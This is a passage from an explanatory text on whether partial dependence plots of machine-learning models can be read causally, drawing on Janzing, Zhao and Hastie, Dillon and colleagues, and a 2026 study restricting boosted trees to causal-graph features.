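The curves show the model's predictions, which may differ from real outcomes. In a simulation, parental income raised school funding, and funding raised graduates' salaries. The direct effect of income on salaries was negative, but a random forest learned a positive one. Even a perfect causal model of the features would not have corrected the forest's error.

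### Describing only the model

Many researchers recommend using these plots only to describe the model. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* tells clinical researchers that partial dependence shows association rather than cause and effect. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, warn against using explanation tools to decide which features to change in order to change outcomes.

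*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a theoretical basis for this position. It distinguishes a real-world feature, such as a patient's blood pressure, from the number entered into the algorithm. Changing the number changes the output, whatever causes the patient's blood pressure. Averaging over the marginal distribution of the other inputs, as partial dependence does, therefore gives a causal effect on the output without any assumptions about the world.

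Zhao argues that explanations of a black box are meaningful only when they are causal, which requires assumptions about how the features affect each other. If a model uses only x2, the partial dependence curve for x1 is flat. But if x1 partly determines x2 in reality, changing x1 will change x2 and therefore the prediction. This is compatible with the position of Janzing and colleagues, because they consider changing a number in the input table, while Zhao also considers changes in the real features.

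When data were collected for prediction, a curve should by default be read only as a description of the model. Such data often lack important confounders, and an accuracy score cannot show whether the back-door conditions hold. Zhao and Hastie say that the plots should suggest causal hypotheses for more careful studies and should not replace experiments. A causal reading can be justified in a randomized trial, where the partial dependence of the outcome on treatment can estimate the average effect if the model is accurate and the other features date from before the treatment.

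Outside a trial, the analyst should draw the causal graph before choosing the model's features. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) gives an example with boosted trees that predict energy use. When the trees could use only features that the graph allowed, the explanation no longer included the number of personnel, which was correlated with energy use but didn't cause it. Restricting a model to causes of the outcome doesn't remove mediators, so the analyst still has to decide whether they want the total or the direct effect for each curve.
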